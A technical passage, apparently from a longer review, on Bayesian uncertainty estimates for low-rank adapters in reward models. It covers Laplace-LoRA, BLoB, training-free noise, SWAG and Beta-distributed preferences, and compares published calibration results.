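A 4096 × 4096 factor is as large as the frozen weight matrix, so storing one for every $A$ and $B$ would cancel the memory savings of LoRA. Yang and colleagues therefore approximate the large factor as $CC^\top$, where $C$ has 4096 rows and only $n_{\mathrm{kfac}}$ columns. They build $C$ up incrementally:

1. Start with $C$ equal to zero.
2. Run the model on some training data and append the new vectors to $C$ as extra columns. The vectors are inputs for $A$ and output gradients for $B$.
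3. Compute a singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits the widened matrix into perpendicular components ordered by size. Keep the largest $n_{\mathrm{kfac}}$ components, scaled by their singular values, as the new $C$.
4. Repeat until the training data run out.

The method never stores the full factor in memory. With $n_{\mathrm{kfac}} = 10$, the value in the paper's appendix, $C$ has 40,960 entries, about 410 times fewer than the full factor. The appendix also gives an adapter rank of 4, though the tables of training settings list 8.

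Discarding components can only remove curvature, so this step makes the posterior wider than KFAC alone would. A wider posterior is usually safer, but what the procedure discards depends on the order of the data. Suppose $C$ has one column, the first vector is $(1.1, 0)$, and 100 copies of $(0, 1)$ follow. If the copies are added one at a time, the procedure drops each one because it is smaller than the stored component. $C$ ends as $(1.1, 0)$, although the full sum has 100 units of curvature in the second direction and 1.21 in the first. Adding all the copies in one batch would keep the second direction. Such a complete failure is unlikely with ten columns and overlapping vectors, but large batches are still better.

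### From the factors to a variance

Write the small factor as $LL^\top$, with the $1/N$ absorbed into it. The precision (inverse covariance) for one weight matrix is then $(L\otimes C)(L\otimes C)^\top + \lambda I$. The Woodbury identity, a standard formula for inverting a low-rank matrix plus a multiple of the identity, gives the matrix's contribution to the variance:

$$\Lambda_\ell = \frac{\lVert G\rVert^2}{\lambda} - \frac{1}{\lambda^2}\,v^\top M^{-1}v, \qquad v = \mathrm{vec}(C^\top G L), \qquad M = I + \frac{1}{\lambda}\,L^\top L\otimes C^\top C.$$

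Here $G$ is the gradient of the reward with respect to this weight matrix, arranged with 4096 rows, and vec stacks a matrix into a vector. $M$ is only 80 × 80 for adapter rank 8 and $n_{\mathrm{kfac}} = 10$. $\Lambda$ is the sum of the contributions from all the weight matrices.

The first term is the variance under the prior alone, and the second is the amount by which the comparisons reduce it. The second term can reduce the variance in at most 80 of the 32,768 directions in each matrix. Even the exact Fisher information would leave the variance in most directions unchanged, because ten thousand comparisons can constrain at most ten thousand of the 6 million directions. If a response is unlike anything in the training data, its variance is therefore close to the prior variance, $\lVert J\rVert^2/\lambda$, where $J$ is the response's gradient.

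Since the variance is a sum over layers, Yang and colleagues could measure how much each layer contributed. On six question-answering tasks with Llama2-7B, almost all of the standard deviation came from layers below the last one. This supports extending the posterior beyond the output layer, but it describes the fitted posterior, not the source of the model's mistakes. They also tried posteriors over the top 8, 16 and 24 layers. Using more than 8 usually gave better likelihoods, but using all the layers was not consistently better than using 24.

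A reward model adds a scalar head to the language model, and developers often train this head in full, without an adapter. A posterior over the adapters alone then omits the head. Developers can capture the head's uncertainty too by adding the head to the posterior as one more block.

### Why not sample the weights?

One could estimate the variance more directly by drawing several sets of adapter weights from the posterior, running the network with each, and comparing the rewards. Yang and colleagues use the linearized formula instead because earlier studies found that it predicts better. They did not compare the two methods themselves, but there is a good theoretical reason to expect this result.

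The Fisher information is the exact curvature for the linearized Bradley-Terry model, so the Gaussian is a reasonable posterior for that model. It can be a very poor posterior for the real network, because most directions keep the prior's full variance and samples move far along them. Suppose the prior precision is 100, so each unconstrained weight has variance 0.01, and a layer's 4096 inputs each have size about 1. A sample perturbs both $A$ and $B$, and the product of the two perturbations adds noise to each output with variance $8 \times 4096 \times 0.01^2 \approx 3.3$, ignoring LoRA's fixed scaling factor. This noise then passes through the layers above, each of which adds its own. The linearized model has no such product term, so its variance stays meaningful even when the sampled networks produce meaningless outputs.

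Linearization gives the wrong variance for a response if the reward is strongly nonlinear over the range of plausible weights. It also needs the gradient of every reward, which takes a backward pass through the model for each response. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) lists this among the method's main limitations.

### Choosing the prior precision

Because so many directions keep the prior's variance, $\lambda$ matters even more here than for the head. Yang and colleagues offer two ways to choose it. The first maximizes the marginal likelihood, also called the evidence, which is the probability of the training labels averaged over all weights drawn from the prior. Under the Laplace approximation its logarithm is

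$$\log P(\text{labels}\mid\hat\theta) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\hat\theta\rVert^2 + \frac{P}{2}\log\lambda - \frac12\log\det(F+\lambda I),$$

where $P$ is the number of weights and $F$ the Fisher information. The small matrix $M$ also gives the determinant, so the search is cheap. Yang and colleagues run 100 gradient steps on $\lambda$. Their pseudocode labels $F + \lambda I$ as the covariance, but it is the precision, and an implementer who copies the label would give the determinant term the wrong sign.

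Setting the derivative with respect to $\lambda$ to zero shows what the search is looking for. If $s_j$ are the eigenvalues of $F$, the best $\lambda$ satisfies

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{\lVert\hat\theta\rVert^2}\sum_j\frac{s_j}{s_j+\lambda}.$$

Each term in the sum is near 1 if the data determine that direction and near 0 if they don't, so the sum counts the determined directions. In the earlier example of a head with features for detail and humour, the data curvatures were 7.96 and 0.5, and the trained weights were 0.97 and 0. The equation gives $\lambda \approx 1.23$ instead of the assumed 1, which would reduce the funny response's variance from 3.21 to 2.84.

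The evidence requires no held-out data. But it assumes that $\hat\theta$ is the peak of the posterior, and in both papers the weight decay was zero, so training never used the prior. The "MAP estimate" was therefore a maximum-likelihood fit, which is how *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) describes it when restating the method.

The second way is to choose the $\lambda$ that best predicts held-out labels. For a reward model, this means averaging the preference probability over the posterior. A standard approximation is

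$$P(y_w \succ y_l) \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right),$$

where $m$ is the reward difference and $v$ the variance of that difference. If $m = 2$ and $v = 2.67$, the probability falls from 88% to 80%. Yang and colleagues found this kind of formula less reliable than simulation on multiple-choice questions, and suspected that the cause was its neglect of covariances between outputs. A comparison has only one reward difference, so a correctly computed $v$ already includes the covariance.

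The variance in this formula pulls every probability towards 50% without changing which response is ahead. Held-out likelihood therefore helps determine the overall size of the variances, but is much less informative about their relative sizes. Yang and colleagues saw a related problem when they restricted the posterior to the last layer. Tuning on held-out data made calibration reasonable, but raised the variance far above the level selected using the evidence. They point out that the resulting posterior is very different from what Bayesian inference would give, because most of the uncertainty should have come from lower layers.

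Neither criterion tests $\lambda$ on the responses where it matters most for a reward model. The evidence uses the training comparisons, and a held-out set usually comes from the same source, but a search for high rewards finds responses unlike those in either set. The 2024 paper on reward models tries many values of the penalty coefficient $k$ but does not report how $\lambda$ was chosen. Adjusting $k$ can't correct for a bad $\lambda$, because a bad $\lambda$ distorts the ratio between the variances of familiar and unfamiliar responses.

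### The diagonal shortcut

A much simpler approximation keeps only the diagonal of the Fisher information, one number per weight. Yang and colleagues tested it on the same six tasks with Llama2-7B and found no consistent gains. With $\lambda$ chosen by the evidence, the diagonal version's average gap between confidence and accuracy across the tasks was 14.6 percentage points, compared with 5.1 for KFAC and 19.8 for the ordinary model. It did worse than the ordinary model on three of the six tasks.

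On one of those, the yes/no dataset BoolQ, the gap was 17.0 points at an accuracy of 86.1%. Overconfidence alone could produce a gap of at most 13.9 points, so the diagonal posterior must have made the model underconfident on at least some questions. To see how that can happen, suppose 100 weights always act together, so that every comparison has $u = (1, \ldots, 1)$, and the factors $p(1-p)$ sum to 10. The data determine the sum of the weights well, but not any single weight. A familiar response depends on the same sum, while an unfamiliar one depends on 100 other weights that no comparison involves.

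| Curvature used | Variance, familiar response | Variance, unfamiliar response |
|---|---|---|
| Full, λ = 1 | 0.10 | 100 |
| Diagonal, λ = 1 | 9.1 | 100 |
| Diagonal, λ = 990 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The diagonal version adds up 100 separate uncertainties that should mostly cancel, so it overstates the familiar response's uncertainty by a factor of 91. Raising $\lambda$ to 990 corrects this, but then the unfamiliar response appears no more uncertain than the familiar one.

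Yang and colleagues' results agree with the first half of this account. When they tuned $\lambda$ on held-out data, the diagonal version nearly matched KFAC, with an average negative log-likelihood (the average of minus the log-probability of the right answer) of 0.575 against 0.573. The diagonal version's trouble therefore came largely from using the evidence to tune $\lambda$. Because these tests used familiar data, they don't establish whether the tuned diagonal version can still tell unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, which matters more for a reward model.

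*Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) uses a Laplace approximation over LoRA weights to protect a model's earlier abilities during fine-tuning. It also notes that a diagonal approximation ignores interactions between weights, and it tries two Kronecker-factored forms as richer alternatives.

### Where the assumptions can fail

KFAC keeps correlations within each matrix but drops those between matrices, so a milder form of the same error remains. Suppose two layers' effects on the reward always add up in the training data, so $u = (1, 1)$, again with factors summing to 10 and $\lambda = 1$. A familiar response, also with gradient $(1, 1)$, has variance 0.095 under the full curvature and 0.18 if the layers are treated as independent. A response on which the layers have opposite effects, with gradient $(1, -1)$, has a true variance of 2, because no comparison constrained the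 difference between the two layers. Assuming independence still gives 0.18. This underestimate is more dangerous than the overestimate, because it assigns a small variance to an unfamiliar combination of familiar effects.

The Gaussian also describes only the neighbourhood of a single trained model. A second training run may reach quite different weights that fit the comparisons equally well but score unusual responses differently. The posterior around the first run gives that solution no weight unless the Gaussian extends that far. Fitting a posterior around each member of an ensemble covers several solutions, but requires training every member.

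Even near one solution, the curvature at a point may be a poor guide to the wider shape of the loss. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026), which proposes a rival method, argues that the Laplace approximation can be poor where curvature is high. For a reward model, very low curvature is at least as much of a concern. As training continues, the reward differences on the training pairs tend to grow, which shrinks the factor $p(1-p)$ in the curvature. This factor is 0.197 at a difference of 1 and 0.0066 at a difference of 5, about 30 times less. A model trained for longer on the same comparisons can therefore end up with a wider posterior. This counteracts overconfidence, but it makes the variance depend on when the developer stopped training.

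Laplace-LoRA may also work poorly with small datasets. Samplawski and colleagues used it to choose which examples to label, starting with 10 training examples and adding 10 per round. It did worse than the other Bayesian methods they tested. They suspect that so few examples gave a poor estimate of the curvature, but they did not test that explanation. Some of them had developed one of the competing methods. The task was answering multiple-choice questions about images, so the result may not carry over to preference data.

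The last assumption is the prior, which is centred on zero adapter weights. At zero, $BA$ vanishes and the model is the pretrained one, which seems a sensible default. The centre has no direct effect on $\Sigma$, but it matters when we use the evidence to choose $\lambda$, because the formula for the evidence contains $\lVert\hat\theta\rVert^2$. LoRA training normally starts with $B$ at zero and $A$ at random values, so part of that norm comes from the random start rather than from training. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* centres its Gaussian on the initial adapter weights instead. With that centre, the squared norm term would measure only how far training had moved the weights.

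A deeper problem, which changing the centre would not fix, is that many settings of $A$ and $B$ give the same product. Multiplying $A$ by 10 and dividing $B$ by 10 leaves every reward unchanged but changes the variance. In the smallest case, with a reward of $ba$ and both weights equal to 1, the prior variance of the reward is $2/\lambda$. With $a = 10$ and $b = 0.1$, the reward is still 1, but its prior variance is about $100/\lambda$. Two reward models that agree on every response can therefore have prior variances that differ by a factor of 50, depending on how training scaled the two matrices relative to each other.

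*Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (Dubovik, Marszałek and colleagues, 2026) avoids this freedom by fixing the outer matrices before training and learning only a small square matrix between them. At rank 8, each adapted matrix then has 64 trainable weights instead of 65,536. A model with 64 adapted matrices would have 4,096 trainable weights, few enough to store the full curvature, including the terms between layers that Laplace-LoRA has to drop.

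## Other ways to make low-rank adapters Bayesian

Laplace-LoRA leaves the trained weights unchanged and measures the curvature around them. Several other methods put a distribution on the adapter weights without computing curvature. Most estimate variance by running the model repeatedly with randomly perturbed weights. A brief search found no reward model trained with any of these adapter methods, so their behaviour on rewards has to be inferred from their formulas.

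### Learning the variance during training

A posterior fitted after training depends on the weights that training reached. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) regard this as a serious limitation. Their method, Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation by Backpropagation (*BLoB*), instead learns the distribution during fine-tuning. It uses variational inference, which adjusts the parameters of a simple family of distributions to approximate the posterior as closely as possible.

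In BLoB, each entry of $A$ has its own independent Gaussian with mean $M_{ij}$ and standard deviation $\Omega_{ij}$, while $B$ remains an ordinary trained matrix. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{F} = -\mathbb{E}_{A\sim q}[\log P(\text{labels}\mid A,B)] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(A)\,\|\,P(A)\big).$$

With a prior of mean zero and variance $\sigma_p^2$ on each entry, the KL term is, up to a constant,

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma_p^2}\big(\lVert M\rVert^2+\lVert\Omega\rVert^2\big) - \sum_{ij}\log\Omega_{ij}.$$

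The logarithm favors larger standard deviations, while the data term reduces them wherever noise would make the predictions worse. Each training step draws one noisy $A$, computes the loss, and updates $M$, $\Omega$ and $B$ by backpropagation.

The noise is only on $A$ because LoRA training starts with $B$ at zero, so noise on $A$ has no effect on the outputs at first. Noise on $B$ would disturb the outputs from the first step, and Wang and colleagues argue that averaging it out would take an impractical number of samples. Keeping $B$ noise-free also halves the extra memory.

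This choice also makes the distribution over the full weight matrix Gaussian. Column $j$ of $W$ is the pretrained column plus $Ba_j$, where $a_j$ is column $j$ of $A$. Since $a_j$ is Gaussian and $B$ is fixed, $Ba_j$ is Gaussian with covariance $B\,\mathrm{diag}(\Omega_{\cdot j}^2)\,B^\top$. At rank 8, the noise in a column of 4,096 weights lies in the 8-dimensional space spanned by the columns of $B$. BLoB assigns no uncertainty to output directions outside this space, though the reward may be sensitive to them. Laplace-LoRA covers them because it includes uncertainty about $B$.

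### How large the learned variance becomes

Near the trained means the loss is roughly quadratic. If the data give a weight a curvature of $f$, noise of variance $\Omega^2$ raises the loss by about $\frac12 f\Omega^2$. Adding the KL terms and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\Omega^2 = \frac{1}{f+\lambda}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{\sigma_p^2}.$$

This is the variance of the diagonal Laplace approximation, which overstates the uncertainty of familiar responses when weights act together. BLoB may partly avoid this problem, because training can move $M$ and $B$ to values where independent noise does less harm.

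The prior width $\sigma_p$ would have no effect on the distribution of $BA$ at a true optimum. Nothing in the objective penalizes $B$, so multiplying $\sigma_p$, $M$ and $\Omega$ by 10 and dividing $B$ by 10 leaves the predictions and the KL term unchanged. Yet Wang and colleagues report that $\sigma_p$ controls a trade-off between accuracy and calibration. A plausible explanation is that their runs stop after 5,000 steps, before the scales of $A$ and $B$ have adjusted.

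The standard deviations $\Omega$ start near zero, but for a weight that no comparison constrains, the standard deviation should grow to $\sigma_p$. Stopping a reward model's training early therefore leaves it too small. Wang and colleagues speed up this growth by training the square root of each standard deviation. At a standard deviation of 0.0001, the gradient from the logarithm then has size 200, compared with about 1 under the usual softplus formula, $\Omega = \log(1+e^\rho)$.

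Later methods let the uncertainty depend on the input. *C-LoRA* (2025) does this with small contextual modules in the adapters, and *BaRA* (2026) also makes the adapter's rank depend on the input. This flexibility is risky for a reward model because the training comparisons contain no evidence about how large the noise should be on responses unlike those in the training data.

### Scoring responses with sampled adapters

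To apply BLoB to a reward model, a developer would replace the data term with $-\mathbb{E}_A[\log\sigma(r_A(x,y_w)-r_A(x,y_l))]$. Both responses in a pair must use the same sampled $A$. This is easy to get wrong because BLoB uses Flipout, which randomly flips signs to give each example in a batch its own noise. If the preferred and rejected responses enter the batch as separate examples, their noise is uncorrelated and doesn't cancel in the reward difference, so their variances add.

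After training, the developer draws $N$ adapters, scores every response with each one, and computes the variance of each response's $N$ scores. The developer should use the same $N$ adapters for all responses to a prompt, so that the responses' average score under each adapter can be subtracted, as in the advantage formula.

Wang and colleagues draw 10 samples and average the predicted probabilities. Ten samples are reasonable for that average but give a poor estimate of a variance. For Gaussian scores, the relative standard error of the variance estimate is $\sqrt{2/(N-1)}$, or 47% at $N=10$, and reducing it to 10% takes about 200 forward passes per response. A search that penalizes variance would also favour responses whose estimated variance happened to be too low, which is another form of the winner's curse.

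Laplace-LoRA needs one forward and one backward pass per response and has no sampling error. The same linearization would work for BLoB. If $G$ is the gradient of the reward with respect to a full weight matrix, that matrix contributes approximately

$$\Lambda_\ell \approx \sum_{ij}\Omega_{ij}^2\,\big(B^\top G\big)_{ij}^2.$$

However, sampling is less dangerous for BLoB than for Laplace-LoRA. Only $A$ is random in BLoB, so perturbations of $A$ and $B$ cannot multiply to produce the large noise calculated earlier.

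### Adding noise to a finished adapter

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models*, start from an adapter that someone has already trained and look for the largest amount of noise it tolerates. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the singular value decomposition $B = U\,\mathrm{diag}(d)\,V^\top$. Replace $B$ with $U\,\mathrm{diag}(d)$ and $A$ with $V^\top A$, which leaves their product unchanged.
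2. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma_q/d_i$ to every entry in row $i$ of the new $A$. A single $\sigma_q$ applies to all layers.
3. Measure the average negative log-likelihood on an "anchor" dataset, with and without the noise.
4. If the change is within a set tolerance, try a larger $\sigma_q$, and otherwise a smaller one. Repeat by binary search.

Shi and colleagues used 500 training examples as the anchor and a tolerance of 0.3% of the original loss. They allowed at most five rounds, enough to narrow the starting range by a factor of 32.

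Dividing by $d_i$ cancels the scale of $B$, so the noise in $W$ has the same size in each direction that $B$ spans. Unlike Laplace-LoRA's variance, the resulting variance does not depend on how training scaled $A$ and $B$ relative to each other.

For a reward model, the anchor would be a set of comparisons and the loss would be Bradley-Terry, again with the same noise for both responses. The comparisons need not come from the original training set, and the model itself can label them. A developer could therefore use the method on a downloaded reward model without its training data, provided that the adapter is available as separate matrices.

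The method is simple, but the shape of its noise does not depend on the comparisons. To first order, the variance of a reward is $\sigma_q^2\lVert U^\top G\rVert^2$ summed over the adapted matrices, and the anchor data affect only $\sigma_q$. For a layer with one output, such as the earlier reward head with weights for detail and humour, the method puts equal noise on every weight. In that example, the average loss on the 42 comparisons is 0.570, and a 0.3% tolerance allows a noise variance of about 0.017 per weight.

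| | Features | Laplace variance | Equal-noise variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | (2, 0) | 0.45 | 0.068 |
| Response C | (3, 0) | 1.00 | 0.153 |
| Response B | (2.2, 2) | 3.21 | 0.150 |

Equal noise makes response C look slightly more uncertain than the funny response B, even though C differs from A only in the well-studied feature. Increasing $\sigma_q$ would not change that order, because it would multiply all three variances by the same factor.

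The overall size of the variance is also hard to interpret, because the percentage is fixed regardless of the number of comparisons. In the example, noise drawn from the Laplace posterior would raise the average loss by about 2.6%. With 100 times as many comparisons in the same proportions, it would raise it by about 0.04%. A constant 0.3% would make the noise too small in the first case and too large in the second. Shi and colleagues prove that their search is equivalent to a generalized form of variational inference, under some conditions on the loss and the prior. But they show only that a matching tolerance exists for each weight on the KL term, not that 0.3% is the tolerance that matches ordinary Bayesian inference.

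Scoring takes as much computation as with BLoB. In one test by Shi and colleagues, ten samples took 1,114 seconds, compared with 118 for the ordinary model. They also tried adding noise only to the last layer, so that the samples could share the computation below it. Ten samples then took 182 seconds and 100 took 924. In a reward model whose last layer is a linear head, no sampling is needed, because the variance has an exact formula.

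### Using the path of the optimizer

SWAG (stochastic weight averaging, Gaussian) takes its variance from the movement of the weights during training. After the usual training, the developer continues stochastic gradient descent at a constant learning rate and saves the weights at intervals. Their average becomes the mean of a Gaussian. For the covariance, *Bayesian Pseudo Posterior Mechanism for Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2025) gives the standard recipe, which averages a diagonal estimate and a low-rank one:

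$$\Sigma = \tfrac12\Big(\Sigma_{\mathrm{diag}} + \tfrac{1}{K-1}\hat{D}\hat{D}^\top\Big).$$

The columns of $\hat{D}$ are the deviations of $K$ saved weight vectors from the running average. *Gaussian Stochastic Weight Averaging for Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2024) applies the method to LoRA weights and describes MultiSWAG, an ensemble of such Gaussians.

SWAG can be applied to a reward model without changing the loss. The developer would keep training on comparisons and then score each response with several sampled adapters, as with BLoB. SWAG's weakness is that it can give too little variance to directions the data don't constrain. If no comparison involved humour, the gradient for the humour weight would always be zero, so the optimizer would never move it and SWAG would give it no variance. A Laplace posterior would give it the full prior variance. In a real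 adapter, SWAG's diagonal term gives some variance to combinations of weights that the data don't constrain, but the amount depends on the learning rate and batch size, which developers choose for other reasons.

### A posterior inferred from demonstrations

A reward model can be Bayesian without a distribution over its adapters. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) replaces a response's fixed features with random factors to represent ambiguity in human judgements. It also treats the final layer's weights as random to represent epistemic uncertainty. In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) keep all the weights fixed and train the model to output a distribution over the probability that a rater would prefer one response to another.

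The model reads $N$ example comparisons before the prompt and response it has to score. These demonstrations indicate what the rater values, so a developer can change the standard without retraining. The head has two outputs per response, a utility $u$ and a confidence score $s$. For a pair, the preference probability $z$ has a Beta distribution, $z\sim\mathrm{Beta}(\mu\tau,(1-\mu)\tau)$, with

$$\mu = \sigma(u_w-u_l), \qquad \tau = \log(1+e^{s_w}) + \log(1+e^{s_l}) + 1.$$

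The mean is the usual Bradley-Terry probability, and the variance is $\mu(1-\mu)/(\tau+1)$. Scoring takes one forward pass per response, though the demonstrations make the input longer. Training minimizes $-\mathbb{E}[\log z]$ plus $\gamma/N$ times the KL divergence from a uniform distribution, where $\gamma$ is a constant.

Hong and colleagues prove that, for a single pair, the loss is lowest at

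$$\tau^* = 2+\frac{N}{\gamma}, \qquad \mu^* = \frac{1+N/\gamma}{2+N/\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=0.1$ and 8 demonstrations, $\tau^*$ is 82 and $\mu^*$ is 0.988. These values match the posterior that a uniform prior would give after 80 comparisons of the same pair, all with the same winner. The 80 comes from the training schedule, not from the data. Extending their algebra to a pair on which raters disagree changes $\mu^*$ but not $\tau^*$. The ideal $\tau$ is therefore the same for familiar and unfamiliar pairs, and any differences in the trained model's $\tau$ come from imperfect fit, so a high $\tau$ is poor evidence that the training data covered similar responses.

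They also describe the bound on $\mu$ as a guarantee against over-optimization. The bound is useful because it stops the predicted probability on a training pair from approaching 1, but it does not prevent a policy from finding new responses with undeservedly high scores.

The experiments, with models of 3 and 4 billion parameters, mainly test whether demonstrations can steer the scores:

- **Accuracy.** On RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can pick the better of two responses, accuracy rose from 60.5% with one demonstration to 70.8% with 64. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model reached 70.2% with none, and fell to 67.8% when given the same 64.
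- **Reversed preferences.** When the demonstrations favoured harmful or dishonest answers, the model followed them on up to 89% of pairs. Hong and colleagues acknowledge the potential for misuse.
- **Mixed preferences.** They reversed a share of the demonstrations and measured how often the model followed the reversed preference. The average gap between the two shares fell from 0.099 with 8 demonstrations to 0.076 with 64. This test uses only $\mu$, so it provides no check on $\tau$.
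- **The KL term.** In a similar test on safety data with 32 demonstrations, the gap was 0.10 with the full loss and 0.25 without the KL term. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training with demonstrations gave 0.26, so the Beta distribution alone brought almost no benefit.

Hong and colleagues also used the model to train a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics with reinforcement learning. The policy solved 53.8% of the 500 problems in the MATH500 test set, compared with 51.4% for a policy trained with a Bradley-Terry reward model and 50.4% for one rewarded for matching the correct answer. The lead over Bradley-Terry is 12 problems, and the score fell to 50.2% when $\gamma$ was 0.5 instead of 0.1.

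The reward in that experiment was $u\log(1+e^s)$, the utility multiplied by the confidence, which Hong and colleagues call a heuristic. Training determines only differences in $u$, so the ranking of responses by this reward can depend on an arbitrary zero point. For example, a response with utility 1 and confidence 2 gets a reward of 2, and one with utility 1.5 and confidence 1 gets 1.5. Subtracting 3 from both utilities leaves every predicted preference unchanged, but the rewards become −4 and −1.5, so the second response now ranks higher.

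## How well calibrated the predictions and variances are

An error estimate for rewards can be accurate in three ways. The predicted preference probabilities can match how often raters prefer each response, the interval around a reward can contain the true reward as often as it should, and the variance can be larger for responses whose scores are further from the truth. Subtracting variance from reward depends mainly on the third. The main tests of Bayesian adapters, however, measure predicted probabilities, and most use multiple-choice questions instead of reward models.

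### Two measures of calibration

A model is calibrated if the answers to which it gives 80% probability are right 80% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures departures from this. It sorts predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, the probability of the model's top answer, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

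Here $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$ and $n$ is the total number of predictions. If a bin contains 100 predictions, each made with about 90% confidence, and 75 are correct, the gap between confidence and accuracy in that bin is about 15 percentage points.

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average negative log-probability the model assigned to the right answer. For a reward model, it is the Bradley-Terry training loss computed on held-out comparisons. On two-way choices, always predicting 50% gives an NLL of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, so a model with a higher NLL scores worse than that baseline.

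ECE can be misleading by itself. Yang and colleagues point out that a completely random model has an ECE of zero, because its confidence matches its accuracy. Such a model has a poor NLL, but NLL mixes accuracy with calibration, so the two measures are best read together.

Preference datasets usually list the preferred response first, so the observed frequency of "first response wins" is 100% in every bin. To correct for this, *RewardUQ* counts every comparison twice, once in each order.

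### How averaging tempers a probability

Averaging over the posterior pulls a preference probability towards 0.5. For a reward difference of 3 with a variance of 2.67, the probit approximation lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.89. Numerical integration gives almost the same answer, 0.895.

Averaging raises the loss from 0.05 to 0.12 when the higher-scored response wins and lowers it from 3.05 to 2.21 when that response loses. It therefore lowers the mean NLL if more than about 7.5% of such predictions are wrong.

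Temperature scaling is a much simpler way to temper probabilities. It divides every reward difference by the same number $T$, which the developer fits on held-out data. Bayesian averaging uses a different divisor for each pair, $\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}$, where $v$ is the variance of the reward difference. Temperature scaling is therefore the natural control: if a single $T$ calibrates the probabilities as well as the posterior does, the variation in $v$ across pairs has not improved calibration.

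### Laplace-LoRA on multiple-choice questions

The original tests of Laplace-LoRA, which Yang and colleagues presented in 2024, used Llama2-7B on six question-answering datasets. They compared methods after 5,000 training steps and chose the prior precision by the evidence. On Winogrande-small, where the model fills a blank with one of two options, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | ECE (points) | NLL |
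|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 67.4 | 31.2 | 3.15 |
| Dropout left on, 10 passes | 67.8 | 29.4 | 2.81 |
| Three checkpoints of one run | 67.4 | 29.7 | 2.58 |
| Three LoRA models | 68.0 | 24.7 | 2.46 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 67.4 | 22.8 | 0.98 |
| Full Laplace-LoRA | 67.3 | 2.1 | 0.60 |

Only full Laplace-LoRA had a lower negative log-likelihood than the 0.69 obtained by always predicting 50%. Last-layer Laplace here covers the adapter weights of the output layer, not a linear reward head.

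The improvement is large partly because the ordinary model was so overconfident. Winogrande-small has 640 training questions, so 5,000 steps with four questions each make 31 passes through them. BoolQ has 9,427 questions, so the same schedule covers it about twice. The ordinary model's ECE on BoolQ was only 4.0. Laplace-LoRA reduced it to 2.1, and averaging three checkpoints reduced it to 1.2. The datasets also differ in difficulty, but a reward model that sees each comparison once, as in *RewardUQ*, probably has much less overconfidence to correct.

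Yang and colleagues also ran a version with a validation set, which let them include temperature scaling. They held out 20% of the training data, picked the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, and tuned both the temperature and the prior precision on the held-out questions. Averaged over the six datasets, the results were:

| Method | ECE (points) | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 18.0 | 1.417 |
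| Temperature scaling | 6.4 | 0.602 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 5.4 | 0.605 |
| Full Laplace-LoRA | 4.8 | 0.573 |

Fitting a single number reduced NLL by about 97% as much as full Laplace-LoRA did. Full Laplace-LoRA still had a lower NLL on all six datasets, though the difference was small. On the three datasets with two possible answers, which are the closest to a preference comparison, its NLL was 0.01 to 0.03 lower.

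The tests on unfamiliar questions matter more for a reward model, because searching for high rewards leads away from the training data. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and tested it on law questions. The ordinary model's ECE was 35.2, compared with 32.7 for three LoRA models and 24.7 for full Laplace-LoRA.

Laplace-LoRA was the best method, but it was still heavily overconfident. Its NLL was 1.74 on law, 1.58 on engineering and 1.50 on health, all worse than the 1.39 it would have scored by giving each of four options 25%. Its NLL on computer science was slightly better than that, at 1.35.

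The posterior should have lowered the model's confidence much more on the law questions than on the science questions. On the science questions in OpenBookQA, Laplace-LoRA reduced the ECE by 9.7 points, from 16.1 to 6.4. On law, where the ordinary model's ECE was more than twice as large, it reduced the ECE by 10.5 points. The ECE fell by 13 to 18 points in the other three subjects, so the variance may have risen on unfamiliar questions, though not nearly enough.

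### Newer models and other adapters

Samplawski and colleagues repeated these tests in June 2026 with Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They kept the adapter rank of 8, the adapted layers, the batch size and the 5,000 steps. Their results for the 8-billion-parameter model, with ECE in percentage points, are much less favourable to Laplace-LoRA:

| Dataset | Training questions | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Ordinary ECE | Temperature scaling ECE | Laplace-LoRA ECE | BLoB ECE |
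|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande, extra small | 160 | 71.7 | 26.4 | 13.2 | 17.7 | 12.6 |
| Winogrande, small | 640 | 76.0 | 22.7 | 12.6 | 18.9 | 10.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,119 | 91.2 | 7.9 | 2.8 | 42.9 | 3.0 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,251 | 96.6 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 35.1 | 1.0 |
| Winogrande, medium | 2,558 | 81.3 | 17.0 | 10.3 | 9.9 | 6.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 4,957 | 92.4 | 5.6 | 3.3 | 7.1 | 3.3 |
| Winogrande, large | 10,234 | 85.9 | 5.3 | 5.8 | 2.3 | 3.5 |

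On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, Laplace-LoRA was severely underconfident. It was right 96.3% of the time, but its average confidence was roughly 61%. In 2024, the same method had reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of Llama2-7B on ARC-Easy from 13.4 to 5.4.

Laplace-LoRA's calibration worsened with model size. On ARC-Challenge, its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 5.7 points at 0.6 billion parameters to 45.7 at 14 billion, while the ordinary model's fell from 36.3 to 5.7.

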